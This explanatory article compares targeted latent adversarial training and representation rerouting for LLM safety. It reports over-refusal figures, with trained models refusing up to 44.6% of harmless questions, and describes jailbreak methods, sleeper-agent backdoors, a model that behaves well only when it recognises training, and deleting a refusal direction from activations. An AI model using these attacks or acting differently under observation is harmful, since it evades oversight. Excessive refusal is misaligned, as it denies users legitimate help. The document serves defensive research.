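# Targeted latent adversarial training and representation rerouting compared

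## Why safety training is also done on hidden activations

Targeted latent adversarial training and representation rerouting are two methods for making a large language model safer. After the model's main training, developers use these methods to train it further on harmful and harmless texts. Both methods act on the model's hidden activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. Most other safety training targets only the output, making refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The researchers who introduced the two methods in 2024 objected that training on outputs tends to leave harmful abilities intact even when the model behaves well.

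### A request, a refusal and a harmful answer

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the request $x$, "How can I synthesize anthrax?", an example from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). A harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ would begin "To synthesize anthrax, you need" and continue with instructions. A refusal $y$ would be "Sorry, I can't do that", the fixed safe reply in the training data of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

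The model first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vectors, computes an update for every token and adds it on:

$$h_t^{(l+1)} = h_t^{(l)} + F_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_t^{(l)}\big)$$

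Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer's own computation, which can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Researchers call the running vector $h_t$ the residual stream. Its values are hidden activations, which many papers call "latents" or "representations". The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The answer therefore has its own activations, separate from the request's. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the activations of the request, while representation rerouting works mainly on those of the harmful answer.

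Activations change with every input, while the weights, the billions of learned numbers inside the layers, change only when the model is trained. Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small dataset. An algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Because adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, alongside each large weight matrix. Xhonneux and colleagues put adapters on all the linear layers of their models. With the adapters switched off, the network is still the original model, so it can also serve as the frozen reference model, the unchanged copy that several losses need for comparison.

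Refusal training is fine-tuning on requests like $x$. The version in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, has a "toward" term, which falls as $y$ becomes more probable, and an "away" term, which falls as $\tilde{y}$ becomes less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pair of answers but measures both against the frozen reference model:

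$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)}{p_0(\tilde{y}|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ is the probability under the reference model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss affects the model. The loss falls when the model favours the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the reference model does. Neither refusal training nor DPO has a term for the residual stream activations that produce this preference.

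### Jailbreaks, backdoors and hazardous knowledge

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including persuasive text, assumed personas, languages with little training data, encoded prompts, ASCII art and unintelligible strings. In the anthrax example, the user might add a string of odd-looking tokens to the question, and the model would then begin to explain instead of apologising.

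A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A malicious actor typically plants it by poisoning the training data. For example, the model might refuse the anthrax question unless the message contains one meaningless phrase. A developer who does not know the phrase cannot write training examples that include it, and tests without it will not reveal the backdoor.

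Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Refusal training leaves this knowledge in the model, where a later jailbreak can extract it. Li and colleagues therefore argue for unlearning, which trains a model to lose some knowledge, because even a jailbroken model cannot give instructions it no longer has. They concede that unlearning has a drawback, since much of this knowledge, particularly in cybersecurity, is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

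Researchers call such behaviours persistent because fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which dormant abilities returned after pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) or after fine-tuning on a few examples. The few-example result is stronger evidence, because a few examples can hardly teach a model a complex skill from nothing, so much of the skill must have been there already. Casper's group also cites work showing that large models resist forgetting in general. Jain and colleagues, whose study both Casper's and Sheshadri's groups cite, compared fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities.

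Any change to the weights that turns $\tilde{y}$ into $y$ on the training prompts satisfies a loss on outputs. The model could therefore learn a small change that makes it detect suspicious requests and apologise, while keeping the machinery for writing the harmful answer. A jailbreak would then only need to prevent the detection. This doesn't prove that training on activations works better, but it shows why good behaviour on ordinary prompts is poor evidence that the harmful capability has been removed. It also shows why researchers test for relearning, which is when lost knowledge returns after a little further training.

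### The measures

The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce output a grader judges harmful. Lower is better. The grader is usually another language model. Xhonneux and colleagues used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues relied mainly on StrongReject, a grader built on GPT-4o. Because the choice of grader affects the ASR, rates from the two papers are not directly comparable, even for the same attack.

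A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so researchers report general ability alongside ASR. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, with four options per question. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction-following, usually over several turns and with scores up to 10. Sheshadri's group used a single-turn version scored from 0 to 1, so Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.839 in their paper and around 8 elsewhere. Neither test reliably detects excessive refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations used the chat template (the formatting that marks a user's message) for the safety tests but not for the utility tests. When they used it for both, an adversarially trained model that had looked useful often refused harmless requests.

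WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues describe the published version as having 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a recent unlearning paper that still uses WMDP alongside MMLU, breaks these down into about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors to the most dangerous material, its components and closely related topics, but leave out the material itself, on the theory that a model that lacks the surrounding knowledge will also lack the most dangerous knowledge.

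Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about that level without changing its MMLU score. A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning to combine the facts into a plan. A low score can also be misleading, since a model may hold more knowledge than its answers reveal, as Li and colleagues note.

### Adversarial training on prompts

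The obvious remedy for jailbreaks is to find them first. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, give the recipe in a line: generate examples that make the model fail, and train on them. Formally this is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

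where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $L$ is the loss and $T(x)$ is the set of changes to the input that the adversary may make. The inner step searches for the worst permitted change $\delta$. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output anyway.

For images, the inner step takes little compute. Pixel values vary continuously, so an algorithm can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Text is made of discrete tokens with no values in between, and an attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from.

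The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guess which token swaps might help, then tests them. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. They credit Mazeika and colleagues with R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. R2D2 trains against GCG suffixes and saves computation by updating them only every few steps, but it still used 299 times as much computation as the alternative that Xhonneux's group proposed. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still starts from the problem that finding strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation.

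A well-funded laboratory might tolerate the cost of adversarial training, but the more serious weakness is that it tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a Mistral-7B model that had been trained against GCG attacks using R2D2. GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose, still succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 69.5%. The R2D2 model also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the refusal-trained model, though the two differ in more than adversarial training, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap.

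Backdoors are harder to fix because adversarial training generally needs an example of the failure, and no such example is available when the trigger is unknown. Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaved when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor.

### Two replies

Latent adversarial training (LAT) computes the loss on the model's outputs but applies the adversarial perturbation to its hidden activations. While the model processes a question about making anthrax, the adversary adds a small vector to the residual stream. In the targeted form, it chooses the vector that makes "To synthesize anthrax, you need" as likely as possible, within a perturbation bound, epsilon, on the vector's length. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the perturbation.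 Activations vary continuously, so the search can follow gradients and takes little time. Real users can't alter the residual stream, and Casper and colleagues say they aren't trying to defend against an attacker who can. The perturbation stands in for all the prompts that nobody has found yet. Some perturbed states correspond to no possible prompt, which Casper's group considers an advantage because the search can then find failures that a search over inputs would miss.

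Representation-control losses use no adversary and apply directly to the model's activations. The loss compares the activations produced by a harmful answer with a target. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, trains these activations to be orthogonal to those of the frozen reference model on the same text, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains them towards one fixed random vector. A second term, the retain loss, keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. The training doesn't specify a replacement for the harmful answer, so the model may write a refusal or nonsense. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes the defence independent of the attack, because the model has to pass through the same kind of internal state to write the harmful answer, however the user phrased the request.

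The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and both need evidence. LAT will help against an unknown jailbreak if bounded perturbations trigger the same failures that the jailbreak would. A representation-control loss will help if harmful text always produces activations similar to those in the training set. It would not stop an attack that produces the same content through different activations.

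### Where the methods came from

Researchers had attacked the hidden layers of image classifiers since at least 2018. Jermyn (2022) proposed latent adversarial training (LAT) in *Latent Adversarial Training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, out of concern that a model might behave well in training because it recognises training, but badly once in use. To expose such a model through its inputs, a tester would have to make it mistake the test for real use. Jermyn therefore placed LAT within relaxed adversarial training, which accepts evidence of possible bad behaviour that is more general than a specific input.

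Casper and colleagues then applied LAT to image classifiers and to language models of up to 7 billion parameters, to remove trojans and resist attacks absent from training. Their untargeted adversary steered the model away from the desired output without aiming at any specific harmful one. At about the same time, Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against jailbreaks with a targeted adversary, but perturbed only the embeddings, where the residual stream begins. Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two ideas by aiming at a specific harmful output and perturbing activations at several hidden layers.

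Representation-control losses come from interpretability research. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, first locating the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty ("reading") and then altering it to change the model's behaviour ("control"). In that paper, "LAT" stands for linear artificial tomography, a technique for reading activations that is unrelated to adversarial training. Li and colleagues turned the control idea into a loss for unlearning, RMU, and the circuit-breaker paper extended RMU into the family of losses that includes RR.

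Largely separate groups developed the two lines of work. Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT co-wrote both the untargeted and the targeted LAT papers, while Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the representation engineering, WMDP and circuit-breaker papers. Each method's first results therefore come from the people who designed it.

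## Training against worst-case changes to hidden activations

Targeted LAT alternates between searching for a harmful perturbation and training the model to refuse despite it. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the procedure on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and most of what follows comes from their paper.

### The training data

Each training example is a triple of a prompt $x$, a harmless completion $y$ and a harmful completion $\tilde{y}$, as in the anthrax example.

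Sheshadri and colleagues generated their triples with other language models. They showed Mistral-7B a few requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and had it write more. They kept the prompts of medium length, clustered them by meaning and took one from each cluster to avoid near-duplicates. Zephyr-7B-beta, a version of Mistral trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. The harmless requests came from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations.

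The harmful answers therefore came from a different model, and the model in training might never have phrased them that way. This seems to matter less than one might expect. In the backdoor experiments, the team used only general harmful text as the target, with no samples of the backdoored model's output, and the training still worked.

### Finding the perturbation

LAT treats the model as two functions applied in sequence. The lower part, $f_\theta$, turns the prompt $x$ into activations at a chosen layer, with one vector per token. The upper part, $g_\theta$, computes the output probabilities from those activations. (In the formula for adversarial training on prompts, $f$ stood for the whole model; from here on it is only the lower part.) LAT adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations, so the probability of a refusal $y$ becomes $P(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta))$.

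The search holds the weights fixed and changes $\delta$ to lower the attack loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(\tilde{y} \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less probable. This is the refusal-training loss with the two answers swapped. The condition on the right bounds the perturbation. Without it, the search could overwrite the activations and produce any output, and training against such changes would do nothing to fix the model's own weaknesses.

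The search algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a step in the direction that lowers the attack loss fastest, checks the length of the result, and shrinks it if it is too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta \nabla_\delta L_{\text{attack}}\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. If a step gives $\delta = (3, 4)$ and the bound $\epsilon$ is 2, the perturbation's length is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so the projection multiplies it by $2/5$. The result is $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2 and the same direction. A perturbation of $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41, which is within the bound, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The arithmetic is the same for real perturbations, which have thousands of coordinates for every token.

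The algorithm repeats this several times for each batch of prompts. Each repetition takes a forward pass through the model to compute the probabilities and a backward pass to compute the gradient. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight repetitions account for about two-thirds of LAT's computation.

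### Training the weights under the perturbation

The roles now reverse. The training step keeps $\delta$ in place, treats it as a constant and changes the weights to lower the defence loss:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(\tilde{y} \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the unperturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. The defence loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.95 = 0.1054 + 0.0513 \approx 0.157$. The search then finds a perturbation that lowers the refusal's probability to 0.3 and raises the harmful answer's to 0.6. The loss rises to $-\log 0.3 - \log 0.4 = 1.204 + 0.916 = 2.12$.

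| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Attack loss | Defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.30 | 0.157 |
| With perturbation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.12 |

Ordinary refusal training would change very little on this prompt, because the model already refuses it nine times out of ten. The perturbation puts the model in a state where it would probably comply, and where the loss is more than 13 times as large. Training then changes the weights so that the model refuses in that state too. The next time the prompt comes up, the search starts again with the new weights and has to find a different weakness. The perturbations are used only during training, so the finished model runs at the same speed as before.

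The second term of the defence loss has the form $-\log(1-p)$ because this flattens out at zero once the harmful answer is improbable. Minimising $\log p$ would be a simpler way to discourage that answer, but $\log p$ has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it forever and wreck the model.

The toy example treats each answer as a single event, which causes a problem in practice. If every token of a 100-token harmful answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.00003. The second term is then almost zero, even though the model is close to writing the answer. An implementation therefore has to apply the term token by token, as the same paper's unlearning formula does.

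### The loss on harmless requests

A model could minimise the defence loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues add a benign loss, which they compute on harmless requests and without any perturbation:

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defence}} + L_{\text{benign}}$$

They tried two versions. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers in the dataset. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model and the frozen reference model with weights $\theta^*$. For a harmless request $x_b$ with the answer $y_b$, the two losses are:

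$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P\big(y_b \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_b))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \text{KL}\Big[P\big(\cdot \mid g_{\theta^*}(f_{\theta^*}(x_b))\big) \,\Big\|\, P\big(\cdot \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x_b))\big)\Big]$$

SFT trains the model to match the dataset, while the KL loss keeps it close to the reference model, a copy from before this training. The two conflict when the dataset differs from what the reference model predicts. Suppose only two words could come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the model in training has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5, and the dataset contains the second word. SFT then pushes the second word's probability up from 0.5 towards 1, while the KL loss, which is 0.082 here, pushes it back down towards 0.3.

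If the original model writes better answers than those in the dataset, SFT makes the model worse. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected this would happen with more capable models. They used SFT for Llama-2 and the KL loss for Llama-3, and report that the KL loss generally gave better results. The KL loss requires an extra forward pass through the reference model. It also preserves any flaws in the original model's answers to harmless requests, which seems acceptable when the aim is to change only its answers to harmful ones.

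### Layers, tokens and bounds

The formulas above describe a perturbation at one layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers and optimize all four perturbations together. On the jailbreak task they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model, and on the backdoor task layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They found in tuning that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, but this is a rule of thumb, and they report no comparison showing how much it matters. A plausible explanation is that if only layer 24 is perturbed, the layers below it never receive a perturbed input, so they aren't trained to correct one.

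The change to the activations has a separate bound at each of the four layers. Under a single shared bound, the search could concentrate the whole change in the layer that responded most strongly and leave the other three untested.

The perturbations are applied only to the prompt tokens. The attack step runs the model on the prompt followed by the harmful answer, and the defence step runs it on the prompt followed by the refusal, so the two runs share only the prompt. A perturbation fitted to a word in the harmful answer would be applied to an unrelated word in the refusal. Perturbing only the prompt also resembles real attacks more closely, since most jailbreaks change only the prompt.

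The team searched over values of the bound $\epsilon$ in every experiment. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the model already refuses under every permitted perturbation and learns little. If it is too large, the adversarial search can force the harmful answer whatever the model's weights are. There is little reason to expect a value that suits one model or layer to suit another.

The shape of the bound is also debatable, because a limit on the perturbation's length permits the same distance in every direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an alternative while training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They compared activations on passages from the books with activations on rewritten, generic versions, and found the directions in which the two differed most. They then rescaled the axes so that the variation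 was equal along each (whitening), applied the bound, and undid the rescaling. As a result, the perturbation can go ten times as far along one axis as along another if activations vary ten times as much along the first.

Under the ordinary bound, adding LAT lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.456 to 0.439. In the whitened runs, the score was 0.440 with LAT and 0.432 without. But the model forgot less about the books in the whitened runs. When the prompt included a summary of the series, a GPT-4 grader scored its familiarity with them at 0.119, compared with 0.039 under the ordinary bound. The whitened runs also used LoRA adapters, which probably explain part of the difference, because the scores changed even for the model trained without perturbations.

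### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

The earlier, untargeted search of Casper and colleagues looks only for perturbations that make the refusal improbable, so it does not use $\tilde{y}$. But a model can fail to refuse in many ways, most of them harmless. For example, a perturbation that turns the output into nonsense fully meets this objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates and MMLU scores as percentages, averaged over three training runs for each trained model. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The many-shot attack, which the team combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with such requests.

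| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| With untargeted LAT | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| With targeted LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

Untargeted and targeted LAT differ most clearly against prefilling and GCG attacks. Prefilling succeeded 37.5% of the time after untargeted LAT and 6.8% after targeted LAT, while GCG succeeded 7.6% and 0.9% of the time. Against both, untargeted LAT did worse than refusal training without perturbations. So perturbing the activations does not help by itself, and can hurt if the perturbations push the model toward irrelevant behavior.

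One possible explanation is that prefilling and GCG both steer the model into the opening words of a harmful answer, as the targeted search does during training. This explanation isn't fully satisfying, since AutoPrompt also searches for tokens that produce a particular answer, and the two training methods hardly differ against it. But every trained model was already at 1% or below on AutoPrompt, which left little room for a difference.

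Targeted LAT's gain in robustness came with a 2.6-point drop in MMLU relative to refusal training, compared with a 0.3-point drop for untargeted LAT. Both LAT models in the table also had adversarial training on their embeddings, using the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but neither result shows the effect of LAT alone.

### Cost, instability and side effects

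Sheshadri and colleagues measure computation by counting forward and backward passes. Their combination of refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT takes about 9 times as much computation as refusal training alone. Embedding attacks without LAT also take 9 times as much, so moving the attack deeper into the network did not increase the count. R2D2, which searches for real prompts, takes 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training alone.

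Counting passes overstates LAT's advantage over R2D2, because it ignores how many passes a GPU can run in parallel. R2D2 still used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. Every training run in the paper took less than 12 hours, and all except R2D2's fitted on a single A100 or H100, the data-centre GPUs common at the time. A university group could therefore run LAT on a model of this size. None of the experiments went beyond 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the required compute grows for much larger models.

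Configuring LAT is a bigger obstacle than the compute it needs. The team describes the configuration as challenging and reports that results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Alternating LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data helped keep training stable, as did code to handle NaNs ("not a number"), the values a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. One NaN can spread through all the weights in a single update. The loss is a likely source of numerical problems, because $-\log(1-p)$ becomes infinite if the attack drives the harmful answer's probability $p$ to 1. Training became unstable when the team combined LAT with R2D2, and they left the combination for later work.

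Targeted LAT also causes excessive refusal, which the original tests barely detected. In those tests, the Llama-3 model trained with targeted LAT complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. But in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same base model on 130 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The base model refused 10.0% of them, compared with 18.6% after refusal training, 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT.

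Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, whereas Yi and colleagues had a language model judge each response and counted evasive answers as refusals. OR-Bench is also designed to provoke refusals of harmless questions. And since Yi and colleagues were comparing targeted LAT with their own method, they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, a model that refuses nearly half of the harmless questions in a set like this would frustrate a nurse or a chemistry teacher, and readers couldn't infer that problem from the 99.8% figure.

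### What changes inside the model

The case for LAT rests partly on the hypothesis, proposed by Sheshadri and colleagues, that attacking the activations helps to remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour. They wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis, and they left the study of mechanisms to others. Some of their data count against complete removal. In the unlearning experiments, retraining on just two examples restored more than half of the lost performance on average, even in models trained with LAT.

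In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT changes the way a model represents refusal. They applied the untargeted form to Llama-2-7B-chat, at the fourth layer only, and compared the result with the original chat model and a version trained against perturbed embeddings.

Their study builds on a discovery by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To estimate the direction, Abbas and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of 100 harmful instructions, did the same for 100 harmless ones, and took the difference. They did this at layer 14 of 32. Anyone who can modify the model's activations can then delete that direction, here a vector $\hat{r}$ of length 1, from every activation $h$:

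$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$$

Removing the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The model keeps everything else it has computed about the request but loses most of the signal that makes it refuse.

Abbas and colleagues deleted each model's own refusal direction and then tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The original chat model refused 20.4%, the embedding-trained model 38.1%, and the LAT model 16.9%. The 95% confidence intervals for the LAT model (13.7 to 20.1%) and the original (16.9 to 23.9%) overlap, so the team's conclusion that LAT did notably worse than the original is too strong. The embedding-trained model's lead over both is much clearer.

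The models differ more sharply in their internal measurements. The team applied singular value decomposition to the differences between harmful and harmless activations. This method breaks a set of vectors down into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains. In the LAT model, the first direction explained 54% of the variation and the second 20%, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. Two directions thus explain about three-quarters of the variation in the LAT model, which makes the refusal signal easier to isolate. The team had expected the perturbations to scatter the signal over many directions. The direction extracted from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models.

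*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation*, a post about the same experiments, reports that the LAT model refused the most when the team deleted the same direction from all three models, although they call the evidence for this improvement inconclusive. They first detected refusals with keywords, but found this unreliable and read every response themselves instead. The 99.8% compliance figure for targeted LAT comes from similar keyword matching.

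These results fit poorly with the idea that LAT removes harmful abilities. If LAT had removed the circuitry for writing harmful answers, deleting the refusal direction should leave a model that neither refuses nor helps. After the deletion, the LAT model stopped refusing about five requests in six, much as a model would if it had learned to recognise harmful requests and kept its other abilities. But this test covered only untargeted LAT at one layer of one model. Targeted LAT trains against the harmful answer at four layers and might affect the model differently. Nobody in this line of work has yet run the same test on it.

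### Later variants

Yi and colleagues replace the gradient search with a direct calculation. Their method, LATPC, simulates a jailbreak by removing the refusal signal during training, an approach they take over from an earlier method called ReFAT. At each step it compares 128 harmful with 128 harmless queries and computes the average difference between their activations, $\hat{D}_l$, at layer $l$. It keeps only the coordinates where the difference varies least from one pair to the next, on the theory that a stable difference is more likely to control refusal. It then subtracts these coordinates from the activations $H_l$ of a harmful query:

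$$\hat{H}_l = H_l - \lambda\, M_l \odot \hat{D}_l$$

The mask $M_l$ is 1 for the coordinates of $\hat{D}_l$ it keeps and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $H_l = (2, 5, 1)$, $\hat{D}_l = (1, 4, 3)$, $M_l = (1, 0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the result is $(1, 5, -2)$. The model has to learn to refuse without the usual sign of a harmful request. This should take much less computation than PGD because there is no inner search, but it prepares the model for only one kind of failure, in which the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one.

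The second half of LATPC addresses excessive refusal while the model is in use. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates whether a query only looks harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the method moves the activations towards those of harmless queries, the smallest distance that brings the estimate back to the threshold.

Yi and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B refused 26.2% of the OR-Bench questions with LATPC, compared with 44.6% with targeted LAT. However, PAIR succeeded more often against LATPC (17.0% of the time) than against targeted LAT (11.3%). There are two reasons to distrust the comparison of refusal rates. The team drew some of LATPC's training data from OR-Bench, and their ablation study reports a refusal rate of 36.2% for the full method, ten points higher than their main results, without explaining the difference.

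The same ablation complicates the claim that latent training provides the protection. Under a random search over prompt templates, the strongest attack tested on this model, the success rate was 67.9% without the runtime correction and 13.8% with it. Most of the protection therefore came from a step that was meant to reduce refusals. On Mistral-7B, however, the correction raised the success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

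He and colleagues keep the gradient search but try to reduce the computation it needs. So far they have tested their method, LAT-ReFT, only on classifiers, such as a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With two labels, pushing the model away from the right one is the same as pushing it towards the wrong one, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent.

LAT-ReFT saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction can change only a few directions in the residual stream, and it has at most 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. To save computation, the method searches for the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model, which lacks the 25% of feed-forward neurons that affect the loss least. It then applies that perturbation to the full model for the training step.

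The defense's success depended on where the correction was applied. When it covered only the last token of the input, GCG succeeded 61% of the time against Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. When it covered the last 20 tokens, the rate fell to 26%. The attack had also altered the earlier tokens, and those changes affected the final position through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on those before it. Applying the correction near the end of the network also worked badly, presumably because the perturbation had by then affected most of the computation. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy used to generate perturbations raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because the resulting perturbations no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did little to protect it.

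Compared with LAT that updates every weight, LAT-ReFT needed 29.6% less computation per step on average and between 57% and 74% less peak memory. It was also less robust. On the film reviews, GCG succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 15% of the time after LAT-ReFT, compared with 2% after full LAT. From the team's figures, the reduction in computation works out at 41% for Qwen-2.5-3B but only 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tried and the one for which a reduction would be most useful.

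## Training harmful activations away from their original values

Representation rerouting (RR) works directly on the activations that harmful text already produces, whereas LAT searches for harmful perturbations. Zou and colleagues report that RR lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%.

### The harmful set and the retain set

The procedure starts with two collections of text. The harmful set, which Zou's group calls the circuit breaker set, contains text whose activations the training should change. To build it, the group had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers, based on a few examples and a wide range of categories. Because they planned to test on HarmBench, they discarded every sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard requests. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts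 share, so this filter catches near copies but not paraphrases.

The retain set contains text whose activations should stay the same. For both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it combined UltraChat conversations with XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, the team added examples of the model refusing harmful requests so the training would not damage its existing refusals.

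Llama-3's refusals also complicate the harmful set. If the model is given "How can I synthesize anthrax?" followed by instructions, the question may already have put it into a refusing state. Its activations would then differ from those during a successful jailbreak, and training would change the wrong ones. Zou and colleagues therefore remove the request and keep only the answer, which begins "To synthesize anthrax, you need".

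The team tested both measures on Llama-3, averaging over six attacks. Adding text that gets past the refusals cut the attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 8.0. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.7. The team used neither measure for Mistral, which they describe as having no trained refusal mechanism.

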